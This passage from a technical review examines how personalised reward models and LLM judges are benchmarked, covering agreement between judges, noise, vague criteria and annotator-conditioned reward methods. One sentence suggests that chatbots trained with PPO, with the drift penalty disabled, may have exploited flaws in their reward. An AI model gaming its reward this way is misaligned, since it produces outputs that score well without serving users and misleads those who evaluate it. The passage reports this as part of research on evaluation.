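They then tested reward models without giving them user profiles. If the pairs differed only in personal fit, these models should score about 50%. Of 17 general-purpose reward models and judges, 16 scored between 60% and 76% in all three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. The exception was a small model, InternLM2 1.8B, which scored between 48.5% and 59.0%.

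Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to a partial overlap between personal and general criteria. Many users' criteria include qualities most people want, such as clear structure or practical advice, so a general reward model can favour answers that meet them without any information about the user. This explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with the claim about equal quality, because an answer written to avoid something nearly everyone wants will usually be worse.

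### Do the pairs differ only in personal fit?

The researchers' own human ratings suggest they don't. Five annotators divided up the answers and rated each from 1 to 5 on three kinds of general quality and on the user's criteria. The ranges below cover the averages for the three subject areas.

| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
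| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| User's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The personal gap is by far the largest, at about 3.4 points. But the rejected answers also score 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on every measure of general quality in every subject area. Some of this may be a halo effect, since annotators who had just judged that an answer missed the user's criteria might also have marked it down for helpfulness. A halo effect seems less likely to explain the gap in factual accuracy.

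The paper's case study shows how quality and preference get mixed. The question is "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", and one of the user's criteria is communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation and suggests how to approach it. The rejected answer, written to avoid that criterion, recommends a more stimulating research topic and never mentions the supervisor. It doesn't address the question, so anyone who asked it would probably be dissatisfied. The paper acknowledges that the criterion resembles ordinary professional etiquette, but still describes both answers as high-quality advice.

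Small average gaps in quality can have a large effect on accuracy, because accuracy depends on how often one answer is better, not by how much. Suppose the chosen answer has better general quality in 40% of pairs and the two answers are equal in the other 60%. A judge that assesses general quality perfectly but has no information about the user gets the 40% right and guesses correctly on half of the rest, for a total of 70%. The average helpfulness gap of about half a point could come from a one-point difference in half of the pairs and none in the rest. The published averages don't give the true share, but they are easily compatible with scores in the 70s without any personalisation.

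So the best score of 75.9% doesn't mean that a model has captured three quarters of people's personal preferences, and the distance from there to 100% doesn't measure what is truly personal. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, and they attribute the gap of over 20 points to genuinely personal preferences. But the labels came from those same criteria, so a judge that reads them should recover the labels whether the criteria are personal or universal. The near-perfect score shows that the labels are consistent, but even a perfect reader of someone's past posts might not reach 98%, since those posts may hold no clue to what the person wanted this time.

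Writing style could also reveal which answer was chosen. Simple classifiers trained on the benchmark's own pairs picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time using only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, though those accuracies are well above chance and close to what some reward models achieved. Their paraphrasing test is more convincing, because the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points when another model reworded every answer. Those models seem to respond mainly to content, which includes general quality as well as personal fit.

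### From the reward to the answers people get

Ma and colleagues also used six reward models, again without profiles, for best-of-n selection, in which a very small chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. A larger language model then scored that answer against the user's criteria on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from about 0.14 for the chatbot alone to 0.23 with the best reward model, InternLM2 7B.

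Reward models that had no information about the users thus improved a measure of personalisation by about two thirds. The scoring helps explain this. As in LaMP-QA, an answer earns credit for each criterion it covers and loses nothing for unwanted material, so a more thorough answer tends to score higher for any user. The score can't reflect a user's preference for a shorter answer.

The researchers also trained the chatbot on each reward model's scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The results ranged from 0.33 with InternLM2 7B to 0.08 with InternLM2 20B, well below the untrained chatbot. The researchers had turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour, so some of the chatbots may have learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

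The paper has only weak evidence for its conclusion that accuracy on the benchmark faithfully predicts these downstream results. The Spearman correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) between the reward models' benchmark and downstream rankings was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. With only six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. InternLM2 1.8B, which scored near chance on the benchmark, came second in both downstream tests. The two older benchmarks that Ma and colleagues tried had correlations of at most 0.14.

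Language models wrote and scored most of this material. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) instead used 550 conversations with 50 real users and had people check each step of personalisation. In the first step, a model inferred lasting facts and preferences from a user's past conversations. Its most common mistake was overgeneralising, for example by concluding from a single translation request that a user "is learning French". LaMP-QA has the same confusion between a momentary need and a stable trait.

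In the second step, models labelled which of these attributes should affect the answer to a new prompt. They marked 40% to 60% as relevant, while each human annotator marked only about 20%. One small model marked "a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

In the last step, five models wrote answers using only the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant. Three annotators compared each answer with a generic one, and judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better. On a scale where 3 is neutral and higher scores favour the personalised answer, people's ratings averaged 3.18, while the model judges' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Several open models gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, such as with "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions barely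 affected people's ratings. These judges were rewarding the appearance of personalisation, in addition to wrongly rewarding general quality.

Training a reward model on the human ratings didn't solve the problem. Three small models reached Spearman correlations of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of the personalised answers. The ratings were a noisy target, since the annotators' correlation with one another was only 0.325. But the models probably still did worse than a fourth annotator of the same kind would, who would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three if the usual formula for averaged ratings holds here.

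These annotators were also judging on behalf of someone else, so their average reflects what strangers agree a user with certain attributes would like, which may differ from what that user likes. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge this and say the user should ideally be the judge. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore poor evidence about personal preference in either direction.

### Subtracting the score without a profile

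Researchers can detect much of the unearned credit given to personalisation by running the same model on the same test with and without the user's profile, then reporting both scores and the difference. The score without the profile shows how well the model does using only general quality and common tastes, and the difference shows what the profile added.

Salemi and Zamani's results look quite different after this subtraction. They report that personalisation improves scores by up to 39%.

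| Model | No profile | User's profile | Profile and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The 39% figure compares Gemma's scores in the first and last columns. The planner is an extra model, trained on thousands of other users' criteria to predict what a particular user will want. The profile alone improved Gemma's score by 22%, Qwen's by 3% and GPT-4o mini's by less than 1%. The planner's share of the improvement could come from personalisation, but the planner may also have learned in training what people who ask such questions usually want. Testing a planner given only the question would help separate these two effects, but the main results don't include one.

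Reward models show a similar pattern. When Ma and colleagues added users' raw past posts to the input of general reward models, accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to training, since these models had learned to score an answer to a prompt and had not been trained to infer a user's current needs from old posts. Using a planner like Salemi and Zamani's to convert the posts into predicted criteria first restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level achieved without a profile.

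They also trained several reward models designed for personalisation. The clearest comparison is for GPO, a method for learning a group's preferences from a few examples, because its version without a profile saw only the question and the answers. The smaller GPO model averaged 66.1% across the three subject areas with a summary of the user's history and 64.0% without it. The larger model averaged 65.3% with the summary and 64.3% without it. The profile therefore accounts for only about two of the 16 points by which the smaller model beat chance. For two of the other methods, even the version labelled as having no profile received some user context, so subtracting its score would understate what the profile contributes.

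Other benchmarks also test models without information about the user. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), these models mostly did about as well as models that retrieved the user's stored memories. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) runs each underlying model on LaMP-QA without a user profile to measure its general ability to answer questions.

Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, applied the control to choices by real users of a Chinese AI assistant. Their profiles are coarse, with seven entries such as age group, education and how often the person clicks "like" or "dislike". On 800 pairs of answers, their trained reward model picked the user's choice 76.9% of the time without a profile and 81.9% with one. The five-point gain was very uneven:

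| Why the chosen answer was better | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the user's present state | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Inferred an underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Matched the preferred style | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% |

Even for the pairs labelled as long-term preferences, the model got 78.5% right with no information about the user, so the label does not guarantee that judging a pair requires a profile. The profile made no difference to half of the pairs and mattered most for style, which an overall average would also have hidden.

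Hong and colleagues checked that the effect didn't come merely from adding text. A profile with no real content changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven entries changed it by 7.3, so the model does use the profile's content. But age and education describe groups, so this doesn't show that the model tailors its judgments to the individual. Testing that requires a comparison with other users' profiles.

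The control also depends on how well the model judges without the profile. Ten hired annotators, who saw the conversation and both answers but no profile, matched the user's choice on 80.7% of the style pairs. The model matched it on only 76.0%, even with the profile. Some of the model's 14-point gain on style may therefore have made up for weak general judgment, and a better judge might have gained less from the same profile.

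## What agreement and disagreement between judges can show

Most developers who generate a rubric have no profiles, so they can't compare scores with and without one. A simpler test is to have several judges apply each criterion to the same answers. The developer treats the criterion as objective if the judges agree and as a matter of taste if they don't. This test can misclassify both kinds of criteria, because judges often agree about qualities that only some people want and disagree about facts.

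### Seeing a difference and caring about it

The largest study of this kind is JudgeProfile, in which Cao and colleagues gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked the better answer overall and, in separate calls, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, empathy or factual accuracy. These attributes are criteria phrased as comparisons. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, once with the answers in each order, which took 182.7 million calls.

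The design splits a judgment into two steps. In perception, the judge compares the answers on each attribute. In weighing, which the paper calls prioritization, it decides how much each difference counts. A logistic formula describes the second step:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each d is +1 if the judge finds more of that attribute in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it sees no clear difference or changes its answer when the order of A and B is swapped. The researchers fit the weights w to the judge's own overall choices, and b accounts for any general leaning towards A or B.

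Two attributes are enough to imitate persons 1 and 2 from the earlier example. Suppose both give accuracy a weight of 2, but person 1 gives detail a weight of +1 and person 2 gives it −1. With b at zero, the formula produces these choices:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Detail | Person 1 picks A | Person 2 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, long) or B (correct, brief) | 0 | +1 | 73% | 27% |
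| A (correct, long) or C (brief, factual error) | +1 | +1 | 95% | 73% |

Both people see the same differences between the answers. Their whole disagreement lies in one weight.

Model judges often behaved like this. When two of them picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. (Both figures leave out two small models that chose the answer shown second about 80% of the time.) In one case, eight judges preferred the first of two answers about home workouts and eleven preferred the second. All 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable judgment on insight found the first more insightful.

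The weights also look like stable traits of each judge. Each judge's weights have a reliability of at least 0.91 when fitted to separate halves of the data, while the weights of two different judges correlate at only 0.61 on average. Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's own attribute readings with the panel's majority reading and fitted the weights again. The new weights still differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.575, and predicted the judges' choices almost as well as before. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer can also refit the weights to a chosen set of labels without changing the readings.

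A small human study found the same pattern. Seven people compared 23 pairs of answers, 21 of them chosen because the models disagreed about them. On those 21, the raters agreed about the better answer 57.6% of the time and about the attributes 92.8% of the time. But the researchers had looked for pairs with easily visible differences, and they asked about only two or three attributes per pair. The study is therefore good evidence that people can agree on the attributes and still choose different winners, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

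Taste may therefore lie in the weights and not in the criteria. "Gives full detail" can be a perfectly clear criterion that every judge applies in the same way, and still describe something that only some readers want. The results for single attributes show how badly an agreement test could mislead a developer here:

| Attribute | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, different winners |
|---|---|---|
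| Level of detail | 93.9% | 92.5% |
| Verbosity | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| Humour | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| Harmfulness | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Final-answer correctness | 88.1% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 83.0% | 64.2% |
| Internal consistency | 76.0% | 59.6% |

A developer who kept only the attributes with the highest agreement would keep verbosity and humour and lose factual accuracy. Part of the drop in the last column is a selection effect, because judges weigh correctness heavily and two judges that assess it differently will tend to pick different winners. But verbosity also has higher agreement than factual accuracy in the first column.

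Judges can nearly always tell which of two answers is longer, but that doesn't show whether longer answers are better. Correctness matched the reference labels more consistently than verbosity did. Picking the more correct answer matched the labels more than half the time in all 17 datasets, while picking the more verbose answer matched them 79% of the time in Nectar and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. These two datasets differ in how their pairs were built and how their labels were obtained, so we can't conclude from this gap that two groups of people have opposite tastes.

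The 85.9% figure also needs some caution, because it counts only the roughly 22% of attribute comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Overall choices were not filtered this way, since each judge made them only once. Without the filter, the judges agree on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall choices, so the advantage disappears. If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, they agree less about attributes than about winners. The judges agree on differences that are plain to both of them, but they often disagree about whether a difference exists. Their disagreement therefore seems to come partly from how they weight attributes and partly from how they perceive them.

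### Vague wording and missing priorities

Low agreement between judges is also hard to interpret, because it can come from differences in taste, unclear wording, rating habits, professional training or noise. Only differences in taste are a reason to personalise the criteria.

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, looked for the cause in the criteria. Their task was to sort sentences from commercial documents by what might persuade a buyer. The three categories were performance, user experience and brand, and obligation and safety. Domain experts wrote three yes/no criteria for each category, and five language models applied all nine to 4,699 sentences.

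Raw agreement would have hidden most of the disagreement between the models. For "financial gain", at least one model answered yes on only 2.8% of the sentences. The panel unanimously answered no on the other 97.2% because those sentences made no such claim. Raw agreement is also high for any other criterion that nearly every answer passes or nearly every answer fails. Rair and colleagues therefore kept only the sentences on which at least one model answered yes, and counted the near ties (three-to-two votes in either direction).

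"Mandatory requirement" did worst, with near ties on 38.2% of its sentences and a unanimous yes on 20.1%. For "perceived quality" the figures were 23.3% and 44.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to a specification gap. Something can be mandatory by law, under a contract or for practical reasons, and the criterion doesn't specify which of these counts, so each judge has to guess. Judges have less to guess about "perceived quality" because the documents use words like "premium".

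This explanation is plausible, but vote counts can't confirm it. A three-to-two split looks the same whether the wording is vague or the judges firmly hold different views. Rewriting the criterion would be a better test, because a clearer version should increase agreement if vague wording caused the split.

Some of the disagreement arose because the task allowed only one label per sentence, not because the criteria were vague. Of the sentences that triggered at least one category, 44.6% triggered two or more. For example, "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" clearly makes one claim about speed and another about ease of use. To choose a label, a judge has to decide which claim matters more, which is the weighing step again.

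Five procurement experts also had the most trouble separating performance from user experience. When they labelled a smaller set of sentences, they split between these two categories on 37.5% of the sentences that triggered a category, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other two pairs. The task needs either a rule about which claim takes priority or permission to give two labels, since sharper definitions wouldn't settle these cases.

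### Rating habits

People don't always rate the criterion they are asked to rate. In the public dataset HelpSteer2, annotators rated chatbot answers separately for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the correctness ratings correlate with overall helpfulness at 0.94, so each rating accounts for about 88% of the variation in the other.

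Correctness and helpfulness should be somewhat correlated, since a wrong answer rarely helps anyone. But an answer can be correct and useless, for example when it answers a different question, and such cases must be rare in ratings with a correlation of 0.94. A likely explanation is a halo effect, in which annotators form one general impression and repeat it for every quality. Two annotators who do this can agree about "correctness" without either checking a fact.

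Another of their datasets contains long answers to everyday questions, some by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on who wrote each answer matches the human ratings 68.1% of the time. The model judges, which read the answers, matched them 65.0% to 71.7% of the time. High agreement with these ratings would therefore be weak evidence that a judge had applied the named criterion.

Habits can also make one group of raters score differently from another. On a set of essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human ratings fell in the top two levels. Three language models and Jev, a classifier built to apply criteria cheaply, each put at most 4.2% of their ratings there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. They call this explanation exploratory. One result counts against it, since a second classifier, Perplexity's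 Decider, used the same criteria and matched the human ratings about as often as the raters matched each other.

A habit that all annotators share raises agreement and can be mistaken for objectivity, or for a personal preference if only one annotator has it.

### Professional schools

Training doesn't guarantee a common standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales with written descriptions of each level, after spending 90 minutes together aligning their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

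Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", the criterion for whether a reply makes clear what an AI can't do. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.203. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored at 4.

The interviews explain why. C gave a high mark only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. More broadly, A looked first for possible harm, B considered whether the user would go on to seek help, and C put most weight on cultural context.

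A constant gap in severity alone can push alpha below zero, so the negative alpha doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. A rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 hardly ranks them at all. This disagreement would largely disappear in a preference pair, because a rater's severity affects both replies equally. But it would decide the result of a checklist, where most replies would pass an item such as "makes its limits clear" by A's standard and nearly all would fail it by C's.

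Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaged ratings match nobody's clinical judgment. That seems right for "boundaries", where the average falls between two rules that can't both apply. But the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of the individual. Since the psychiatrists were judging what would be safe for someone else, whoever runs the service has to choose a standard and write it into the criterion rather than rely on ordinary personalisation.

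Sometimes a particular community sets the standard for quality. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with blind and low-vision people in Britain and residents of two Indian states to write rubrics for images of objects such as a guide cane or a Keralan snake boat. Outsiders might agree completely about such an image, but their agreement would be weak evidence of whether the people who use the object find the image appropriate.

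### Noise

As with the ratings of art, separating noise from stable disagreement requires repeated judgments from the same person. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so the low correlations between their ratings reflect both professional disagreement and ordinary inconsistency. But inconsistency can hardly explain C's 332 identical marks.

Model judges are noisy too. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items, so they disagreed about 13% of the time despite having identical standards. If two different judges of similar reliability also disagreed on 13% of items, that would not be evidence that their standards differ.

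How much a judge's scores vary between runs depends partly on its settings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, scored the same news summaries repeatedly with five judges. Disagreement between runs was near zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero, and reached 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna. But a judge that gives the same result on every run can still be arbitrary. When Cao and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, judges chose the same answer as more readable only 68.5% of the time, and the same answer as more factually accurate 78.6% of the time. Rerunning a judge on the same prompt with the answers in the same order would not reveal this instability.

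### Human agreement by subject

Human agreement depends on the subject, but less than one might expect if checkable matters produce agreement and matters of taste don't. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of long AI-written research reports. At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

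| Subject | Fleiss' kappa | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | about 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | about 74% |
| All subjects | 0.428 | 71.4% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | about 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | about 67% |

The approximate percentages assume that two experts would agree half the time by chance, which reproduces the published 71.4% agreement for the whole dataset. Two experts agree only about eight percentage points more often in law than in the arts, and even in law they disagree on roughly one pair in four.

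Verifiable facts may not fully explain the difference, although Lv and colleagues describe law and science as more verifiable. Reviewers had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw any, so the experts were mostly choosing between two acceptable reports. Some of the extra agreement in law may therefore come from shared expectations about what a legal analysis should cover. The instructions also fixed some of the weights in advance. If the qualities conflicted, experts were to put answering the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Without that rule, they might have disagreed more.

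The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, and their best rubric generator reached 65.7%. That limit is too low because each label is a majority vote, which is easier to predict than one expert's vote. A model that predicted the majority view could score above 71.4% without any information about individual taste.

### Panels that agree with each other but not with people

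Han and Kim tested the specification-gap explanation. They divided the rubrics of three datasets into 75 smaller criteria, had five judges from three companies apply them, and identified the criteria on which the judges disagreed most often. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrote 23 of these more clearly, using the judges' reasons and, where available, examples of answers that passed or failed. As a control, it also rewrote 23 criteria chosen at random from the rest. It saw no human ratings.

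On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the judges agreed with each other more when the wording was clearer. Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control, so the choice of criteria mattered, not just the editing. But the judges' rank correlation with the expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any real improvement there was probably very small.

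The result did not hold on the other two datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogue. On both, agreement among the judges changed by less than 0.05, which Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting.

Clearer wording can increase agreement between judges without making them right. For example, "mandatory requirement" could mean required by law or necessary in practice. If an editor replaces it with "required by law", the judges no longer have to guess and will agree more often. But if the buyers cared about practical necessity, the judges will agree on the wrong meaning. Only evidence from people can show whether the new wording has the right one.

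Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied the gap between models and people directly. Their most informative comparison has five model judges and three human raters score the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. They treat each rater's scores as a vector, with the average subtracted. If two sets of scores have correlation r, the angle between them is

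θ = arccos |r|

Scores that rise and fall together perfectly are 0° apart, and unrelated scores are 90° apart.

The average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's ratings, so a judge compared with the average has an easier target than a person compared with a single colleague. To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues set one human rater aside and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. The correlations in the table are between individual raters.

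| Rubric | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person | Model's angle | Person's angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 60.7° | 56.4° |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 73.1° | 63.8° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 75.4° | 64.4° |

On linguistic acceptability, models agree with each other about as much as people do, but a model agrees with a person only 58% as well as another person does. A developer who looked only at agreement between models might therefore wrongly conclude that the panel was as good as a human one. Agreement between models and people, relative to agreement between people, is 66% for hallucinations and 88% for task quality, which covers checkable requirements of the task.

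A bigger panel would help only up to a point, because averaging removes each judge's own errors but keeps the ones they share. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, the average of an unlimited number of such judges would correlate with one person's ratings of linguistic acceptability at about 0.35, roughly the same as a single other person's ratings would. The average of a very large group of people would reach about 0.60.

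Mukherjee and colleagues count the hallucination rubric as subjective, although whether an answer contains an invented claim is a question of fact. Their division between rubrics therefore doesn't separate facts from opinions. The models' consensus on hallucinations matches human ratings poorly, but this doesn't prove that the models are wrong. The human raters agreed only weakly with each other, and some may have missed invented details that a model caught. Settling the question would require checking the claims rather than counting votes on either side. The models' consensus matched human ratings better on only one rubric, so it is hard to say which feature of that rubric helped.

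Quite different kinds of judge can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how often three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in the cases where Jev most confidently disagreed with the human label. They did so 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be fair readings, because among the cases with several human raters, most had divided the raters. But the models nearly always gave the same answer, so a developer who looked only at their answers would think the criterion was clear even in cases that people found close.

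### What an agreement test can certify

An agreement test can show that the judges on a panel apply a criterion in the same way to answers like those they have seen. It works only if a fair number of answers in the sample pass and a fair number fail, and if the judges give the same verdicts when asked again in a different order. The test is useful because a criterion that judges apply inconsistently adds noise to the reward, whether it describes quality or taste.

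To test for general quality, a developer has to ask people whether meeting the criterion makes an answer better. Persons 1 and 2 both see that A gives full detail, but they disagree about whether the detail improves it. They agree that the error in C makes C worse. This agreement is stronger evidence if they checked the facts independently, and weaker if they share a source or a habit. Where outside evidence exists, the developer should use it directly rather than take a vote.

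Disagreement between judges establishes less than agreement does. It shows that the panel has no common standard for the criterion as written, but the criterion itself may be flawed. If the judges still disagree after clearer wording, repeated judgments and a check of the facts, the more likely explanation is that they weigh considerations differently. Even then, the panel's vote shows only the size of the split, and predicting whether the next reader will prefer A or B requires information about that reader.

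## Reward models that take the annotator as an input

An annotator-conditioned reward model receives the prompt, the answer and some information about the person whose judgment it predicts. That information may be a list of numbers fitted to the person's earlier choices or a written description of what they like. The information can change which answer the model picks only when people prefer different answers.

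### What knowing the annotator is worth

Barreto and colleagues use a game to explain the benefit of knowing the annotator. A player picks answer A or answer B and scores a point if a randomly drawn person prefers the same answer. Let z be the probability that a given person chooses A, and E the average over people. A player who picks without knowing who the person is can average at most max(E z, 1 − E z) points per round, while a player who knows can average E max(z, 1 − z), which is never lower.

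Suppose half of the population chooses A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average of z is 0.5, so the uninformed player is right half the time whichever option they pick. The informed player picks A for one group and B for the other, and is right 90% of the time. The remaining 10% is noise in people's own choices.

Knowing the person improves the score only for people whose more likely choice differs from the majority's. If half the population chose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6, both players would always pick A and score 0.75. In the earlier three-person example, knowing the person doesn't help with B against C, because everyone prefers B.

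The formula also gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the informed player knows each z exactly, while a real model has to estimate it from a few labels. Barreto and colleagues derive an error bound which implies that, when people agree, a model that distinguishes between them may need more data than a pooled one to reach the same accuracy. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound also favours collecting each label from a different annotator, but separating taste from noise takes several judgments by the same person.

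### From error rates to individual ratings

Researchers modelled individual annotators long before they had reward models. In 1979, Dawid and Skene estimated how often each observer made mistakes, assuming that every case had one true answer. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes later work that treats disagreement as information. In 2022, Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's rating separately, and Gordon and colleagues let an evaluator choose a "jury" of simulated annotators by their characteristics.

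Fleisig and colleagues' model predicts how offensive a particular annotator will find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. With only the text, its average error was 0.88 points. Adding demographic details and the annotator's answers to a short survey about their online experiences reduced the error to 0.69. Including an ID number for each annotator raised the error to 0.92, perhaps because a language model makes better use of descriptions than of arbitrary numbers.

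These differences between annotators aren't necessarily matters of taste. Fleisig and colleagues argue that people in the group a text targets are often better placed than the majority to judge whether it is harmful. So a developer may have good reason to model individual annotators even when some of them are mistaken.

A person's stable pattern can also be hard to see in one judgment. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. They removed as much of the sentences' content as they could from a numerical representation of each response. A classifier then identified the annotator 57.3% of the time from one response and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% by chance. Personalised reward models often have only three to thirty choices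 per person.

### Shared features and personal weights

Most of the numerical methods write a user's reward as a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ turns a prompt x and an answer y into a short list of numbers, or features, which are the same for every user. The vector w_u holds user u's weight on each feature. The formula resembles the one in JudgeProfile, where judges gave different weights to 87 named attributes. This model instead learns the features from people's choices, so nobody has to explain their reasons, but the features have no names.

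In training, the developer adjusts the features and all the annotators' weights together, so that the Bradley-Terry formula makes each annotator's choices as probable as possible. This requires an annotator ID on every label. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and looks for the weights that minimise

Σ −log σ(w · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)])

over that user's few choices. This is ordinary logistic regression with one unknown per feature, so it is fast and cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

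Suppose the two features are accuracy and detail. The long answer, A, scores one point higher than B on detail and the same on accuracy, and one point higher than C on both. Person 2 chose B over A, which suggests a negative weight on detail. They also chose A over C, which suggests that the two weights add up to more than zero. Person 2 therefore seems to value accuracy more than they dislike detail.

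Person 1's choice of A over C, taken alone, also shows only that the sum is positive. Logistic regression therefore has the same ambiguity as the label-consistency filter, and resolving it requires more of person 1's choices.

### How the numerical methods differ

Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model (RFM) and allow the weights to be positive or negative. *LoRe* (low-rank reward modelling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires weights that are at least zero and sum to one. It assumes that in a table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each possible answer, every row is a mixture of the same few basic rows. Since LoRe can't give detail a negative weight, it needs one basic reward that favours detail and another that favours brevity.

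Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, borrow an idea from psychology. Each person has an ideal point in a space of answers and prefers the answer closer to it. The model builds every ideal point by mixing a small number of prototypes, so a new user needs only mixing weights. If f(y) is an answer's position and a_u the user's ideal point, the score is

−‖f(y) − a_u‖² = −‖f(y)‖² + 2a_u · f(y) − ‖a_u‖²

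The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. This leaves one term that all users share and a weighted sum that depends on the user, so PAL is closer to the other methods than it looks. In a second variant, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this variant is a special case of the weighted sum.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which adapts a reward model to each user without fitting new weights. An encoder network takes the user's labelled pairs and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Training favours distributions that predict the user's choices and penalises those that are far from a shared starting distribution. The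 spread of the distribution indicates how uncertain the model is about a user, which helps a developer choose the most informative question to ask next.

The variational reward factorization (VRF) of Lee and colleagues combines an encoder with the weighted sum. The encoder turns each labelled pair into a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, and the method multiplies these so that clearer evidence counts for more. Each basic reward has its own Gaussian in the same space. A user's weight on basic reward k depends on how close the two Gaussians are:

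w_uk ∝ exp(−distance² / τ)

The constant τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. VRF gives a wide Gaussian to a user with few or inconsistent choices, whereas LoRe and RFM give every user a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. Once it has processed the user's choices, VRF computes the weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds in the same test for methods that fit weights by optimisation.

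### What simulated users can show

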